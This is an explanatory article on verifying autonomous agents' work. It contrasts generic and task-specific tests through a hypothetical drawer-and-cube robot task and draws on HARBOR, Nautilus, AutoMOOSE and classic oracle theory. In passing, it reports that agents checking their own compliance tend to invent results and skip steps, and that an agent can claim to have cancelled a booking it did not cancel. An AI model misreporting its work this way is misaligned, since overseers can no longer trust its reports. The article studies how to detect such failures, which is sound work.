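# Task-Agnostic Tests for Autonomous Agents, and Tests That Agents Write for the Task at Hand

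## How an agent's work is tested

An autonomous agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a simulator or a database. Agents write software, prepare scientific simulations and change customers' bookings, often without a person following each step. Developers therefore use automatic tests to decide whether the finished work is fit to use. Many of these tests are task-agnostic (or generic), meaning that a developer writes them once and applies them unchanged to every task. Others are task-specific, with a pass condition that comes from the requirements of one task. Work can pass every generic test and still not meet the requirements of its task, as a small example shows.

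### The cube and the drawer

*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents build simulated tasks for training robots. One request to the system involves a table with a drawer and a cube 4.5 cm wide. A robot arm should pick up the cube, put it into the open drawer and close the drawer. The attempt counts as a success if the cube remains inside and the drawer is "largely closed".

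Suppose an agent receives this request and builds the scene, the arm and the controls correctly, but writes a success condition that checks only the cube's position and not whether the drawer is closed. The simulation loads and runs, the sensor readings have the right format, the arm moves as commanded, and every check passes. A robot trained in this simulation could drop the cube in, leave the drawer open and score 100%. The request is real, but the error is invented for this example.

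The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and checks. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. HARBOR, a harness for robot training, divides the work into stages separated by *gates*, which are checks that must pass before the agent may start the next stage or deliver its work. When a gate fails, the harness returns the error message and the observed values to the agent for repair. After a fixed number of retries, it refers the problem to the user. Li and colleagues write that the checks in one group "do not prove semantic correctness".

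The agent does this work at *inference time*, when a trained model is doing a task. (The robot's control policy is still being trained at that point, but the language model that builds the simulation is not.) During development, engineers can pick the tasks in advance and write a test for each one. At inference time the request may be new, so it has no test unless a person or an agent writes one then.

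A *candidate* is one finished attempt at a task. A *verifier* is a program that reads the evidence from a candidate and returns pass or fail for the whole task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides this evidence into the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's messages and tool calls, and the final state of the files or database the agent worked on. When both are relevant to a requirement, the paper's verifiers rely on the final state. An agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it, and only the database shows whether the booking was canceled.

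A *test* needs an *oracle*, which is a way to tell a correct result from an incorrect one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, a tester can judge that answer only by using a rule from outside the function, that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The paper lists seven sources for an oracle, including a written specification, a second program that does the same job, and a person's own criteria. The source that looks weakest is whether the program crashes or produces malformed output. Most of the checks in the drawer example use this kind of oracle. It works on any task because it needs no specification, but according to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), it mainly catches failures that surface when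 the program runs and can miss silent errors of meaning.

The agent in the example has produced a *misconfigured task*, a setup that runs and has a valid form but poses or solves a different problem from the one requested. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) separates three questions about a generated robot simulation: whether it runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it achieves what the user intended. The simulation with the cube and the drawer runs, and a robot can complete the task, but doing so does not achieve what the user intended.

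### Task-agnostic and task-specific tests

The two kinds of test differ in whether the pass condition depends on what the task requires. One way to tell them apart is to keep the work fixed and change the request. If the user had wanted the drawer left open, a check that the simulation runs would give the same result on the same files, but a check that success requires a closed drawer would have to change. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 160 tasks, uses task-specific tests. Every version of every task has its own verifier, and for robot tasks the verifier reads the positions of objects, their contacts and the states of joints. The faulty success condition leaves out one of these, the state of the drawer's joint.

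Some checks are harder to classify. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) gives examples from a harness in which agents prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage.

**A schema check** tests whether an input file uses permitted elements and attributes in permitted places. The schema of GEOS, the simulator in this study, has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes. A test can be specific to one program or branch of science and still be task-agnostic. This check works only for GEOS, but it is the same for every simulation that a GEOS user might request. In one experiment, giving the model documentation and worked examples raised the number of schema-valid files from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but the number of accepted simulations stayed at zero. Even after a further routine had cleaned up the declarations and references in the files, they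 did not meet the requirements for the requested starting state or well controls.

**A physical conservation law** also provides a task-agnostic check, even though it concerns the content of the result, because mass is conserved whatever the user requests. In a closed domain, the increase in stored carbon dioxide must equal the mass injected. During development of the harness, a request specified injection at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The generated files used 10 or 5 kg per second and never stopped injecting. The mass-balance check still passed, because the stored gas matched what the simulation had injected. The harness selects its physics checks to suit each simulation, and leaves out the mechanical ones when a simulation covers only fluid flow. But it bases this selection on the physics that the agent has set up, which may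 differ from the request.

**A generic check that reads values from a task file** is a task-specific test. Taverniers and colleagues also compare the injection rate and stopping time in the input file with those in the request. A programmer can write this comparison once and use it for many tasks, but the required rate of 2 kg per second comes from this task's request. The rejected rate of 10 kg per second would have been correct if the user had requested it.

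If the agent, rather than the user, filled in the task file, the check compares the work with the agent's reading of the request instead of the request itself, so a misreading can pass. The carbon dioxide harness uses a language model to extract the requested parameters from the user's text, so errors in the extraction carry over to any check that relies on the extracted values. In the drawer example, a task file whose only entry was "cube inside drawer" would match the faulty success condition.

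### Three meanings of coverage

Developers often use coverage to describe how thorough a test suite is. The word has three meanings in this field, and a suite with high coverage in one sense may still have low coverage in the others.

Coverage most commonly means the share of the code, or of the agent's tools, that the tests exercise. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, apply it to systems where several agents share work. They count which permitted tools each agent has used and which handoffs between agents have taken place. Across ten such systems, their generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted pairings of agent and tool and 36 of 48 handoffs. They note that even full coverage of this kind "does not, by itself, guarantee semantic correctness". In the drawer example, a test suite can reach 100% by running every line of the agent's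 success condition, even though the line about the drawer is missing, because missing lines aren't counted.

Coverage can also mean the share of the requirements that the tests check. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a report on agent-written software that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. They avoid a single trust score because, they argue, there is no empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number. The drawer task requires the cube to be inside and the drawer to be largely closed, so a test of the cube alone covers one of the two requirements. Measuring coverage this way reveals the omission, provided that the list of requirements includes both.

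The third meaning is the share of faults that the tests detect. Researchers usually estimate it by mutation testing, in which they make copies of a working program, each with one small fault (*mutants*). The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests distinguish from the original. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of the same kind of multi-agent system by, for example, removing a handoff or lifting a restriction on a tool. The best of three ordinary test suites scored 0.717 when detection required a change in the agents' observed coordination, and 0.559 when it required a forbidden tool call.

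In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the developers' tests for ten widely used open-source agents. They measured how many lines the tests ran and how many planted faults they detected in the parts of each harness that process the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and detected 34% of the faults. For all ten agents, the percentage of faults detected was lower than the percentage of lines run. The tests for Kimi Code, the best tested of the ten, ran 93% of the lines but missed 29% of the faults.

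A mutation score can also miss faults that were already in the original, because researchers make mutants by altering what exists. The agent's success condition has no drawer clause to delete or weaken, so a suite could detect every mutant of that condition and still accept the faulty condition itself.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A test can pass incorrect work or fail correct work. These two errors are usually shown in a table that compares whether the work is correct with the test's result.

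| | Test returns pass | Test returns fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Work meets the requirements** | Correct acceptance (true positive) | False rejection (false negative) |
| **Work does not meet the requirements** | False acceptance (false positive) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

The drawer example is a false acceptance. Anthropic's guide describes a real false rejection. In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the user than the one the benchmark's designers intended, but the model failed the evaluation as written.

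Two rates summarize the table. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct work that the test accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong work that it rejects:

- true positive rate = correct candidates that pass ÷ all correct candidates
- true negative rate = wrong candidates that fail ÷ all wrong candidates

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way when scoring verifiers that agents have written. A verifier that crashes or times out on a candidate gets no credit for it, but the candidate still counts in the denominator. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the opposite convention, in which a true positive is a test that rightly fails. In that tradition the purpose of a test is to catch a fault, so catching one is the positive result.

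Suppose ten agents each build the drawer task. Six candidates are correct, three omit the drawer from the success condition, and one crashes on loading. A generic suite that checks only whether the simulation runs will pass the six correct candidates and the three that omit the drawer. Its true positive rate is 6 of 6 (100%), and its true negative rate is 1 of 4 (25%).

Suppose a task-specific verifier puts the cube in the drawer, tries the drawer in different positions and checks what the success condition returns. It rejects all four wrong candidates, for a true negative rate of 100%. But its writer took "largely closed" to mean "completely shut", so it also rejects two correct candidates that tolerate a gap of a centimeter, which the request allows. Its true positive rate is 4 of 6, or 67%.

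The generic suite judges seven of the ten candidates correctly and the task-specific verifier eight, but they make opposite kinds of errors, which a count of correct verdicts doesn't show. The count also depends on the mix of candidates. If nine of the ten were wrong, a program that always returned "fail" would be right 90% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore add the two rates, in percent, and subtract 100. On this scale, the generic suite scores 25, the task-specific verifier scores 67, and a program that always returns the same verdict scores 0.

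## What generic test suites check, and why they are kept generic

The generic suite in the drawer example checked only whether the simulation ran. Suites in real harnesses check much more, including the robot's controls, the reward calculation and, in some sciences, whether the results obey physical laws.

### HARBOR's gates

HARBOR, which Li and colleagues presented in June 2026, automates robot reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy controls the robot and receives a numerical reward for what it does. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts so that it earns more reward. Before training can start, an engineer normally spends days or weeks installing the simulator, building the task, writing the reward and connecting the training program. HARBOR assigns each of these stages to an agent and puts gates between them. (Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration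 for Training LLMs with Environments* concerns an unrelated framework with the same name.)

In the task generation stage, the agent builds the scene, the starting positions, the ending conditions, the robot's actions and its observations. The gates require that:

- the task loads
- the values the code sets at a reset match the state of the simulation
- the goal appears in what the policy observes
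- an attempt ends when the gate forces its ending condition
- the observations have the right order, shape and values.

The gate tests an arm's controls by sending random commands and checking that they produce the expected target position and that the arm moves there. A mismatch points to an error in the controller, the simulated physics or the calculation of joint angles.

In the drawer task, these gates could detect an arm that moves left when told to move right, but probably not a success condition that doesn't depend on the drawer. Forcing an attempt to end shows that the ending mechanism works, but not that the agent chose the right condition for ending the attempt.

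A reward usually combines several terms, such as one for reaching the cube and one for lifting it. The reward gates require that the total is a finite number, that it matches the expected value, and that the terms add or multiply to it at every step. If HARBOR is also tuning the reward, the trained policy must reach a target success rate. This last gate doesn't independently test the task, because the agent that built the task also wrote the condition that defines success. With the faulty drawer condition, a policy that always left the drawer open could pass.

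Domain randomization means varying physical properties at random during training, so that the policy can cope with a real robot that differs from the simulated one. The gates check that each variation takes effect. If a cube normally weighs 100 grams and the sampled multiplier is 1.2, the simulated cube must weigh 120 grams, and the variation must apply correctly again after a reset. For sensor noise, the gate compares the same run with and without noise and checks that the difference has the configured size. Because the gates only check the simulation against its configuration, a multiplier of 12 would also pass if the agent had configured it. Li and colleagues used human feedback to adjust the ranges for their real robots.

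When a gate passes, HARBOR saves the work and the next stage builds on it. When a gate fails, the agent tries to repair the fault. If its retries run out, HARBOR marks the stage as unresolved and prompts the user to step in.

Harnesses outside robotics follow the same pattern. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent loads data, validates it, calculates and writes a report, in that order. The harness checks the shape and type of each output before the agent may continue, and halts the run after a limited number of retries. *StateGate* (2026) also hides the instructions and tools for later stages, so the agent cannot skip ahead. If a check fails, the agent gets a list of what is missing and repeats the stage.

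### How much the gates helped

Li and colleagues tested HARBOR's parts on Push-Cube, a task from the robot simulation benchmark ManiSkill in which a robot pushes a cube to a target. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran each of five stages ten times with the full harness, with one part removed at a time, and with no harness. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded.

| Stage | Full harness | Without gates | Without stored experience | No harness |
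|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the software | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Connecting the training program | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Generating the task | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Generating the reward | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Tuning the training | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total out of 50** | **48** | **41** | **32** | **29** |

The drop from 48 to 29 does not measure the effect of the gates alone. The agent with no harness also lacked HARBOR's separate parallel agents and its stored experience, which consists of templates, reference material and advice from people. Removing only the gates cost seven successes, while removing only the stored experience cost sixteen. (Without the separate parallel agents, the total was 46.)

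The figure of 41 is also too high. Without gates, the stage that connects the training program counted as successful ten times out of ten, but it had a hidden defect. The program that should have made a video of the robot produced no frames, yet finished with exit code 0, which means "no error". HARBOR's gate for this stage requires a video whose picture changes from frame to frame, so an empty video fails. A generic test suits this kind of defect because the video should show movement whatever task the user requested.

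The full harness took 44 minutes for the five stages, compared with 33 minutes without gates, but its estimated cost was lower, at about $71 compared with about $80.

Ten runs per stage are enough to show a large effect. Connecting the training program succeeded in all ten runs with the full harness and in three of ten with no harness, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. For the gates, the largest difference in any one stage is nine successes against six. By Fisher's exact test, a gap of at least that size would appear about 30% of the time even if the gates made no difference. The totals of 48 and 41 are stronger evidence, but all of these runs used the same model and the same simple task, so they cannot show how much gates would help with a harder task such as the drawer. The experiment also does not count how often a task passed every gate and still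 differed from the request.

Li and colleagues also give totals for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6: 48 with the full harness, 32 without gates and 18 with no harness. These totals do not appear to have been measured separately. Every stage time is the Opus time multiplied by 1.15, allowing for rounding, and in explaining the success rates (S.R.) they write, "we therefore lower S.R. mainly on those three stages".

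Li and colleagues apply their caution about semantic correctness to HARBOR as a whole, not just to one group of checks. They present the gates as a way to expose common engineering failures before later stages build on them.

### Nautilus and published scores

A month before HARBOR, *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described a harness for connecting robot policies to benchmarks. When a researcher asks for a policy to be evaluated on a benchmark, agents write the *wrappers*, the code that lets the two exchange observations and actions. Nautilus has six kinds of check, called Sensors.

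| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Pre-action filter | Whether a command could destroy data, before the command runs |
| Render-time auditor | Whether generated setup files depend on private or prebuilt components that would stop a user from rebuilding the system |
| Interface verification | Whether the formats of observations and actions match the required interface and stay the same across tasks |
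| Specification comparison | Whether the policy and the benchmark agree on names, data types, the shape of actions and the control mode |
| Smoke ladder | Whether a series of short, increasingly realistic test runs works |
| Cross-run verification | Whether independent runs of the same benchmark wrapper support the same conclusion |

The harness compares the specifications before the compute-heavy programs start. For example, the benchmark LIBERO labels its camera picture "agentview_rgb", while the policy π0 requires the label "image". Nautilus can generate code that changes the label. If the benchmark and the policy use fundamentally different actions, the harness stops and reports the mismatch.

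For a benchmark, the smoke ladder starts with ten random steps in the simulator. It then runs 100 steps in which the reward must be finite and must vary. Depending on the kind of benchmark, the last test is either an exchange of messages with a policy that returns random actions or a short training run in which the error must fall. The ladder stops at the first failure, so the agent knows whether to repair the installation, the reward or the connection. When a policy is too large to load on the setup machine, Nautilus can test the connection by replacing the policy's output with random numbers of the right shape. This checks that messages get through, but not whether the robot does anything useful.

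Jin and colleagues check whether a benchmark wrapper measures the right thing by running several released policies through it and comparing each policy's success rate with the one its original publication reported. This can reveal errors that do not stop the program. If a wrapper reversed the signal that opens and closes the gripper, the evaluation might still run to the end, but a good policy would score badly.

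In 15 of 16 pairings of policy and benchmark, the score was within 2.2 percentage points of the published one. The exception was π0 on RoboTwin, which scored 42.6% against a published 46.4%. Jin and colleagues set no fixed limit for a pass because the publications do not report variation between runs consistently.

A second experiment measured how often evaluations ran to the end and how often they also gave the right score. Jin and colleagues removed the code for one benchmark from a policy's software and asked agents to rebuild the connection. With Claude Opus 4.7 and no special harness, every evaluation ran to the end, and 95.4% gave a score close enough to the published one, compared with 98.7% with Nautilus. When the agents also had to rebuild the benchmark's side instead of reusing a verified version, every evaluation still ran to the end, but only 87.6% gave the right score. With Claude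 Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 79.2%. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the paper reports ten trials per setting, and some of its percentages, such as 62.6%, are impossible with ten trials.

The comparison also depends on choosing the right published number. On the benchmark RoboCasa, one policy has a published score of 15.7% for one group of tasks and 6.1% overall, so a measured score of 15% could look right or wrong depending on which number is used. Even with the right number, matching a low score is weak evidence that the wrapper works. The policy OpenVLA scored 4.0% on ManiSkill against a published 4.8%, but a broken wrapper might score about as low. A newly requested task, such as the one with the drawer, has no published score to compare against.

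Jin and colleagues do not list the errors their checks miss, either in their limitations or in their appendix on Sensors, though they do write in the appendix that a Sensor "does not add new task logic". In the limitations, they warn that Nautilus gives simulators a common interface but not common physics, so researchers should still report simulator-specific effects.

### Tests against physical laws

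Some tests apply throughout one branch of physics, so they are narrower than checks that suit any program but broader than checks written for one task. The mass-balance check for stored carbon dioxide is one example, and *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses a set of such tests. Its agents prepare simulations of how the microscopic structure of metals changes, and a component called the Skeptic tests each completed simulation against laws chosen to suit its equations.

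One set of tests covers grain growth. Copper consists of small crystals called grains, and when the metal is hot, large grains grow at the expense of small ones. The number of grains must therefore never rise, and in two dimensions it should follow the law

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k × t

where N₀ is the number of grains at the start, N(t) is the number at time t, and k is a positive constant that depends on the temperature. A graph of 1/N(t) against time should be a straight line. The Skeptic measures the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line, and requires at least 0.90.

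Simulations of an iron-chromium alloy separating into two phases get different tests. Total chromium may drift by at most one part in 100,000, the energy must fall overall, and the composition must move towards the known equilibrium. The grain-growth suite also contains one task-specific test, which compares the initial number of grains with the number requested.

Manna and colleagues tried the system on 25 requests for grain-growth simulations. It produced an input file that the simulator could read for all 25. In 19 cases the simulation ran to the end and the number of grains fell, and 15 of these also followed the law. A suite that checked only whether the simulation finished and the number of grains fell would have accepted the other four.

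Some rejections of this kind may be false. In a separate example with 15 grains at 450 kelvin, the agent's simulation had an R² of 0.749 and a comparison simulation written by a person had 0.750, so both would have failed. One of AutoMOOSE's agents, commenting on the run, gave the small number of grains as one likely reason for the poor fit.

The law can also hold when the material is wrong, because k can be any positive number. In four of the 25 tasks, the system used placeholder constants instead of the values for copper, which made the boundaries between grains far too mobile. Three of the four still met the straight-line requirement and failed only the gate for running to completion. The paper gives conflicting reasons for that failure, saying both that they broke down at the first step and that they ran out of time. If they had finished, they could have passed every gate with the wrong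 material.

### Reasons to keep a suite generic

The reason the sources develop most fully is the saving in work and money. Jin and colleagues point out that researchers who connect every combination of policy, benchmark and robot separately repeat the setup, smoke tests and validation each time. With N policies, M benchmarks and K robots, the work grows in proportion to N × M × K, which a shared interface reduces to N + M + K. For ten policies, six benchmarks and four robots, that is 240 pieces of work without the interface and 20 with it. In their experiment with Opus, an accepted trial cost $6.36 on average when the agent could reuse a verified benchmark, and $14.80 when it had to rebuild one. These figures cover the whole job of connecting a policy to a benchmark, so applying the argument to tests alone is an inference, but a modest one, since a developer has to write the check for an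 empty video only once.

A fixed suite also lets a person review the tests once and reuse them many times. In Nautilus, a maintainer checks a benchmark before marking it as verified, and agents can read the list of verified benchmarks but not change it. HARBOR's gates are written in structured natural language so that users can inspect and edit them. Neither paper gives one-time review as a reason to keep tests generic; that is an inference from their designs. But if the reviewer misses a faulty test, the fault affects every task that uses the suite.

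Results are easier to compare when every run faces the same tests. Manna and colleagues fixed their pass conditions before running the 25 tasks, and they argue that the Skeptic provides a reproducible standard that does not depend on the language model or the wording of the request. When Nautilus adapts a policy to a benchmark, it changes only the policy's side, so that other policies still face the same benchmark. One can infer that if each agent wrote its own tests, a higher pass rate could mean either better work or easier tests.

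Generic tests can also be independent of the agent they test. According to *StateGate*, agents that check their own compliance on complex tasks are prone to inventing results and skipping steps. Jin and colleagues likewise want each stage to depend on evidence that a program can check, rather than the agent's own report.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives an example of an agent's assumptions distorting a test. After an analysis program warns of a possible bug, a language model writes a small program that calls the suspect code so that the analysis can examine it. In one case, the model correctly allowed a number to take its full range of values, but then added a condition that excluded some of them before the call, and the bug might occur only with those values. A fixed check detects this loss by comparing the range at the start with the range that reaches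 the suspect code. Such checks, the paper explains, "do not rely on assumptions introduced by the LLM". They do not establish that the small program preserves every behavior relevant to the warning.

These sources argue for tests that are independent of the agent's reports and assumptions. We can infer that generic tests are also independent of how the agent understood the request, but only partly. HARBOR's success-rate gate uses the agent's success condition, and its domain-randomization gates use the ranges the agent configured. If the agent misunderstood the request, these gates check whether it implemented the misunderstanding correctly. The check for a moving picture uses none of the agent's choices, but it also uses nothing from the request, so it cannot detect that the agent built the wrong task.

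## Why a generic suite must miss some errors

Adding more generic checks often catches more errors, but a short argument shows that no generic suite can judge all work correctly, however many checks it contains.

### The argument

Two requests for a simulation with a table, a drawer and a cube can have the same scene, robot, sensors and controls but define success differently. Under HARBOR's request, which we can call the *closed-drawer request*, an attempt succeeds if the cube remains inside the drawer and the drawer is largely closed. Under the *any-position request*, which we invented for comparison, an attempt succeeds if the cube is in the drawer, however far open the drawer is.

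If an agent delivers a simulation whose success condition checks only the cube, the simulation is correct when the request allows any drawer position but wrong when the request requires the drawer to be closed.

Let w be the finished work and r the request. Let correct(w, r) be true when w meets the requirements of r, and let G(w) be the generic suite's verdict on w.

1. G(w) depends only on w. The request is not an input, because a task-agnostic suite has no knowledge of what the task requires.
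2. For some work w there are two requests, r₁ and r₂, such that correct(w, r₁) is true and correct(w, r₂) is false.
3. The suite therefore returns the same verdict on w under both requests. If G(w) is "pass", the suite makes a false acceptance under r₂. If G(w) is "fail", it makes a false rejection under r₁.

The agent delivers identical files in both cases, so a suite that checks only the files must give the same result for both. Passing them misses an error for the user who wanted the drawer closed, while failing them rejects good work for the user who didn't care about the drawer.

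Adding generic checks doesn't help, because their combined verdict still depends only on w. Randomness doesn't help either, because a suite that passes these files with probability q has a true positive rate of q and a true negative rate of 1 − q on the pair. These rates add up to 100%, so on the scale that Yin and colleagues use for verifiers, every generic suite scores 0 on this pair.

The first premise is true by definition. It doesn't cover a fixed program that also reads the request, such as a language model that compares each request with the finished work using the same instructions every time. The second premise could fail for a robot that does only one job. It is hard to deny for an agent that takes requests in ordinary language, because changing one number or condition in a request often makes correct work wrong.

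To avoid all false rejections, a generic suite must pass any work that would be correct for some request. Even the strictest such suite can reject only work that would be correct for no request, such as a simulation that won't load or an arm that moves left when told to move right.

### The drawer task at HARBOR's gates

Li and colleagues list HARBOR's gates by stage. The earliest gates run before the agent has written the task. They require, for example, that the software imports, that random actions earn finite rewards and that the simulator can produce a valid video. These gates would give the same results for both drawer requests.

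The next table gives the result of each remaining gate for a simulation whose only error is that its success condition ignores the drawer. These results are inferences from the published descriptions, since Li and colleagues did not test this error.

| Gate | Likely result for the faulty drawer task |
|---|---|
| **Task generation** | |
| The task loads | Pass: the faulty condition is valid code |
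| The arm follows its commands | Pass: the success condition doesn't control the arm |
| Reset values are right, the goal is visible to the policy, and a forced ending works | Pass: the cube's goal is visible, and the ending mechanism works |
| Observations have the right order, shape and values | Pass: they may even include the drawer's position |
| **Reward generation** | |
| The reward is finite and matches the expected value | Pass, if the expected value comes from the same misunderstanding |
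| The reward terms combine to the total | Pass: the sum is right even if a term for closing the drawer is missing |
| The trained policy reaches the target success rate | Pass, once the policy reliably puts the cube in the drawer |
| **Domain randomization** | |
| Each physical property changes by the sampled amount | Pass: the cube's weight doesn't depend on the success condition |
| The variation applies again after a reset | Pass, for the same reason |
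| Sensor noise has the configured size | Pass, for the same reason |
| **Connecting the training program** | |
| A training step runs and the evaluation writes its results | Pass: the results file exists |
| The video shows movement | Pass: the arm moves |
| The learning curves and standard measurements are present | Pass: the curve shows success by the faulty condition |
| **Tuning the training** | |
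| Every trial writes the standard measurements | Pass: the files are complete |
| The evaluation gives an unbiased average and the video shows movement | Pass: the average is an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity |
| The tuned settings learn faster and earn more reward than the defaults | Pass, if tuning improves performance on the faulty task |

The gate on the success rate looks like the best chance of catching the error, but it relies on the agent's own success condition. The rate it measures is

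P(cube inside),

while the rate the user cares about is

P(cube inside and drawer largely closed).

The robot can't leave the cube in the drawer and close the drawer more often than it leaves the cube in the drawer, so leaving out a requirement makes the gate easier to pass. Suppose the target is 90%, and in 1,000 attempts the robot leaves the cube inside the drawer 940 times but closes the drawer in only 20 of those. The gate records a 94% success rate and passes the work, although the robot did what the user asked only 2% of the time.

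If the agent instead required the drawer to close further than its rails allow, the success rate would be zero and the policy would fail the gate. The gate can therefore expose some conditions that are too strict, but not conditions that are too loose. HARBOR can also revise the reward and retrain until the policy reaches the target. If the condition is faulty, this trains the robot more thoroughly for the wrong task.

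HARBOR has other ways to notice the problem. Li and colleagues describe some gates as "softer semantic checks", and HARBOR also uses feedback from the robot's behavior when it tunes a reward. On the real drawer task, this feedback showed that the robot wasn't lifting the cube high enough and was hitting the drawer. An agent could also notice an open drawer by comparing a video of the robot with the user's request, but that comparison would be a task-specific test.

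Nothing in the paper suggests that HARBOR made this error. Li and colleagues write that HARBOR built consistent versions of the task in four simulators. The trained policies succeeded in 93.9% of simulated attempts in IsaacLab, 78.1% in Genesis, 64.8% in ManiSkill and 12.2% in MJLab. Li and colleagues also tried each policy ten times on a real robot, and the IsaacLab policy succeeded six times. A person watching those attempts would see whether the drawer closed, but only after training ended.

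### What testing theory established

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what tests can prove. Some of their results concern the choice of inputs, and others the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. The argument about generic suites concerns the oracle.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that suitable tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. This may seem to contradict the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The theorem, however, depends on two strong conditions. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain them as properties of a *criterion*, which is a rule for what counts as a thorough set of test inputs:

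- **Reliability:** if the program passes one set of inputs that satisfies the criterion, it passes every such set.
- **Validity:** for every error in the program, some set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

To prove the theorem, suppose a program passes one thorough set. By reliability, it passes every thorough set. If it contained an error, then by validity it would fail at least one of them. So the program contains no errors.

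It is hard to know that a criterion is both reliable and valid. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is not usually enough for reliability. According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties. They also cite a 1980 result by Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand that for any given program, a criterion has at least one of them. If a criterion isn't valid for a program, no thorough set reveals any of the program's errors, so the program passes every thorough set, which makes the criterion reliable. A criterion can therefore be reliable only because its tests consistently miss the error.

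Howden's result applies to task-specific tests too, so it doesn't explain what is special about generic ones. The 1975 theorem also assumes that someone can tell whether the program passed. In the drawer example, a tester could try the success condition with every combination of cube and drawer positions. The condition returns "success" when the cube is inside and the drawer is open, but the tester can't know that this is wrong without the request.

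In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker concluded that in many cases it is unrealistic to assume that an oracle is available. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if working out whether its output is correct would take an extraordinary amount of time. The drawer task is testable by this definition, because anyone who has read the request can see that an open drawer should not count as success, but a generic suite doesn't include that oracle.

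*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) revises an older formal framework in which a single built-in oracle, ok(t, p, s), judged program p on test t against specification s. The paper replaces that oracle with a set of possible oracles, each written o(t, p), so that researchers can ask which one to choose. The specification is no longer an input to the oracle, but a tester can choose a different oracle for each specification, whereas a generic suite uses the same oracle for all of them.

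They then define two properties of an oracle, for a given program, specification and test:

- An oracle is *complete* if correct behavior always passes.
- An oracle is *sound* if behavior that passes is always correct.

An incomplete oracle can reject correct behavior, and an unsound one can accept incorrect behavior. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects an output of 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the application. They also point out that the older framework required only that correct programs pass, so an oracle that passes everything satisfies it. They write that oracles are rarely sound in practice, often because they observe only some of a program's outputs or stored values.

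In these terms, a generic oracle that is complete for the any-position request can't be sound for the closed-drawer request. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, state more generally that test oracles "cannot, in general, be both sound and complete". They define both properties against a *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Someone may still be able to write an oracle with both properties for a particular task.

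Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification, and in 245 it came from other information about correct behavior, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concerned *implicit* oracles, which detect obvious faults such as crashes, and 56 concerned what to do when no automatic oracle is available. Many generic checks for agents are implicit oracles.

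### Full coverage and a wrong result

A team that can't check correctness directly may measure how thoroughly its tests exercise the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five such coverage measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. They are for *regression testing*, which looks for signs that an agent has become worse after a change to its instructions, tools or model.

Suppose a team asks an agent to build the closed-drawer task ten times, in different words and with two different models, and all ten simulations ignore the drawer. With some invented but possible figures, the measures could look like this:

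| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools used ÷ tools available | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Decision-path coverage | Different sequences of actions and tool calls seen ÷ estimated number possible | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| State coverage | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different states seen and λ is the number expected | n = 150, λ = 50: 0.95 |
| Boundary coverage | Extreme values of tool settings tried ÷ all listed extremes | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
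| Model coverage | Models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

One way to estimate the number of possible paths is a formula from ecology, which Bhardwaj borrows:

estimated paths = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many paths seen only once suggest that others remain undiscovered. If the ten runs followed two paths twice each and two others three times each, f₁ is zero and the estimate is four paths.

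Bhardwaj combines the five measures with a geometric mean, so a very low score on one pulls down the total. Here the mean is 0.99, even though all ten simulations are wrong. None of the formulas depends on whether the result is correct. Bhardwaj notes that tool coverage measures only whether the agent uses a tool, not how.

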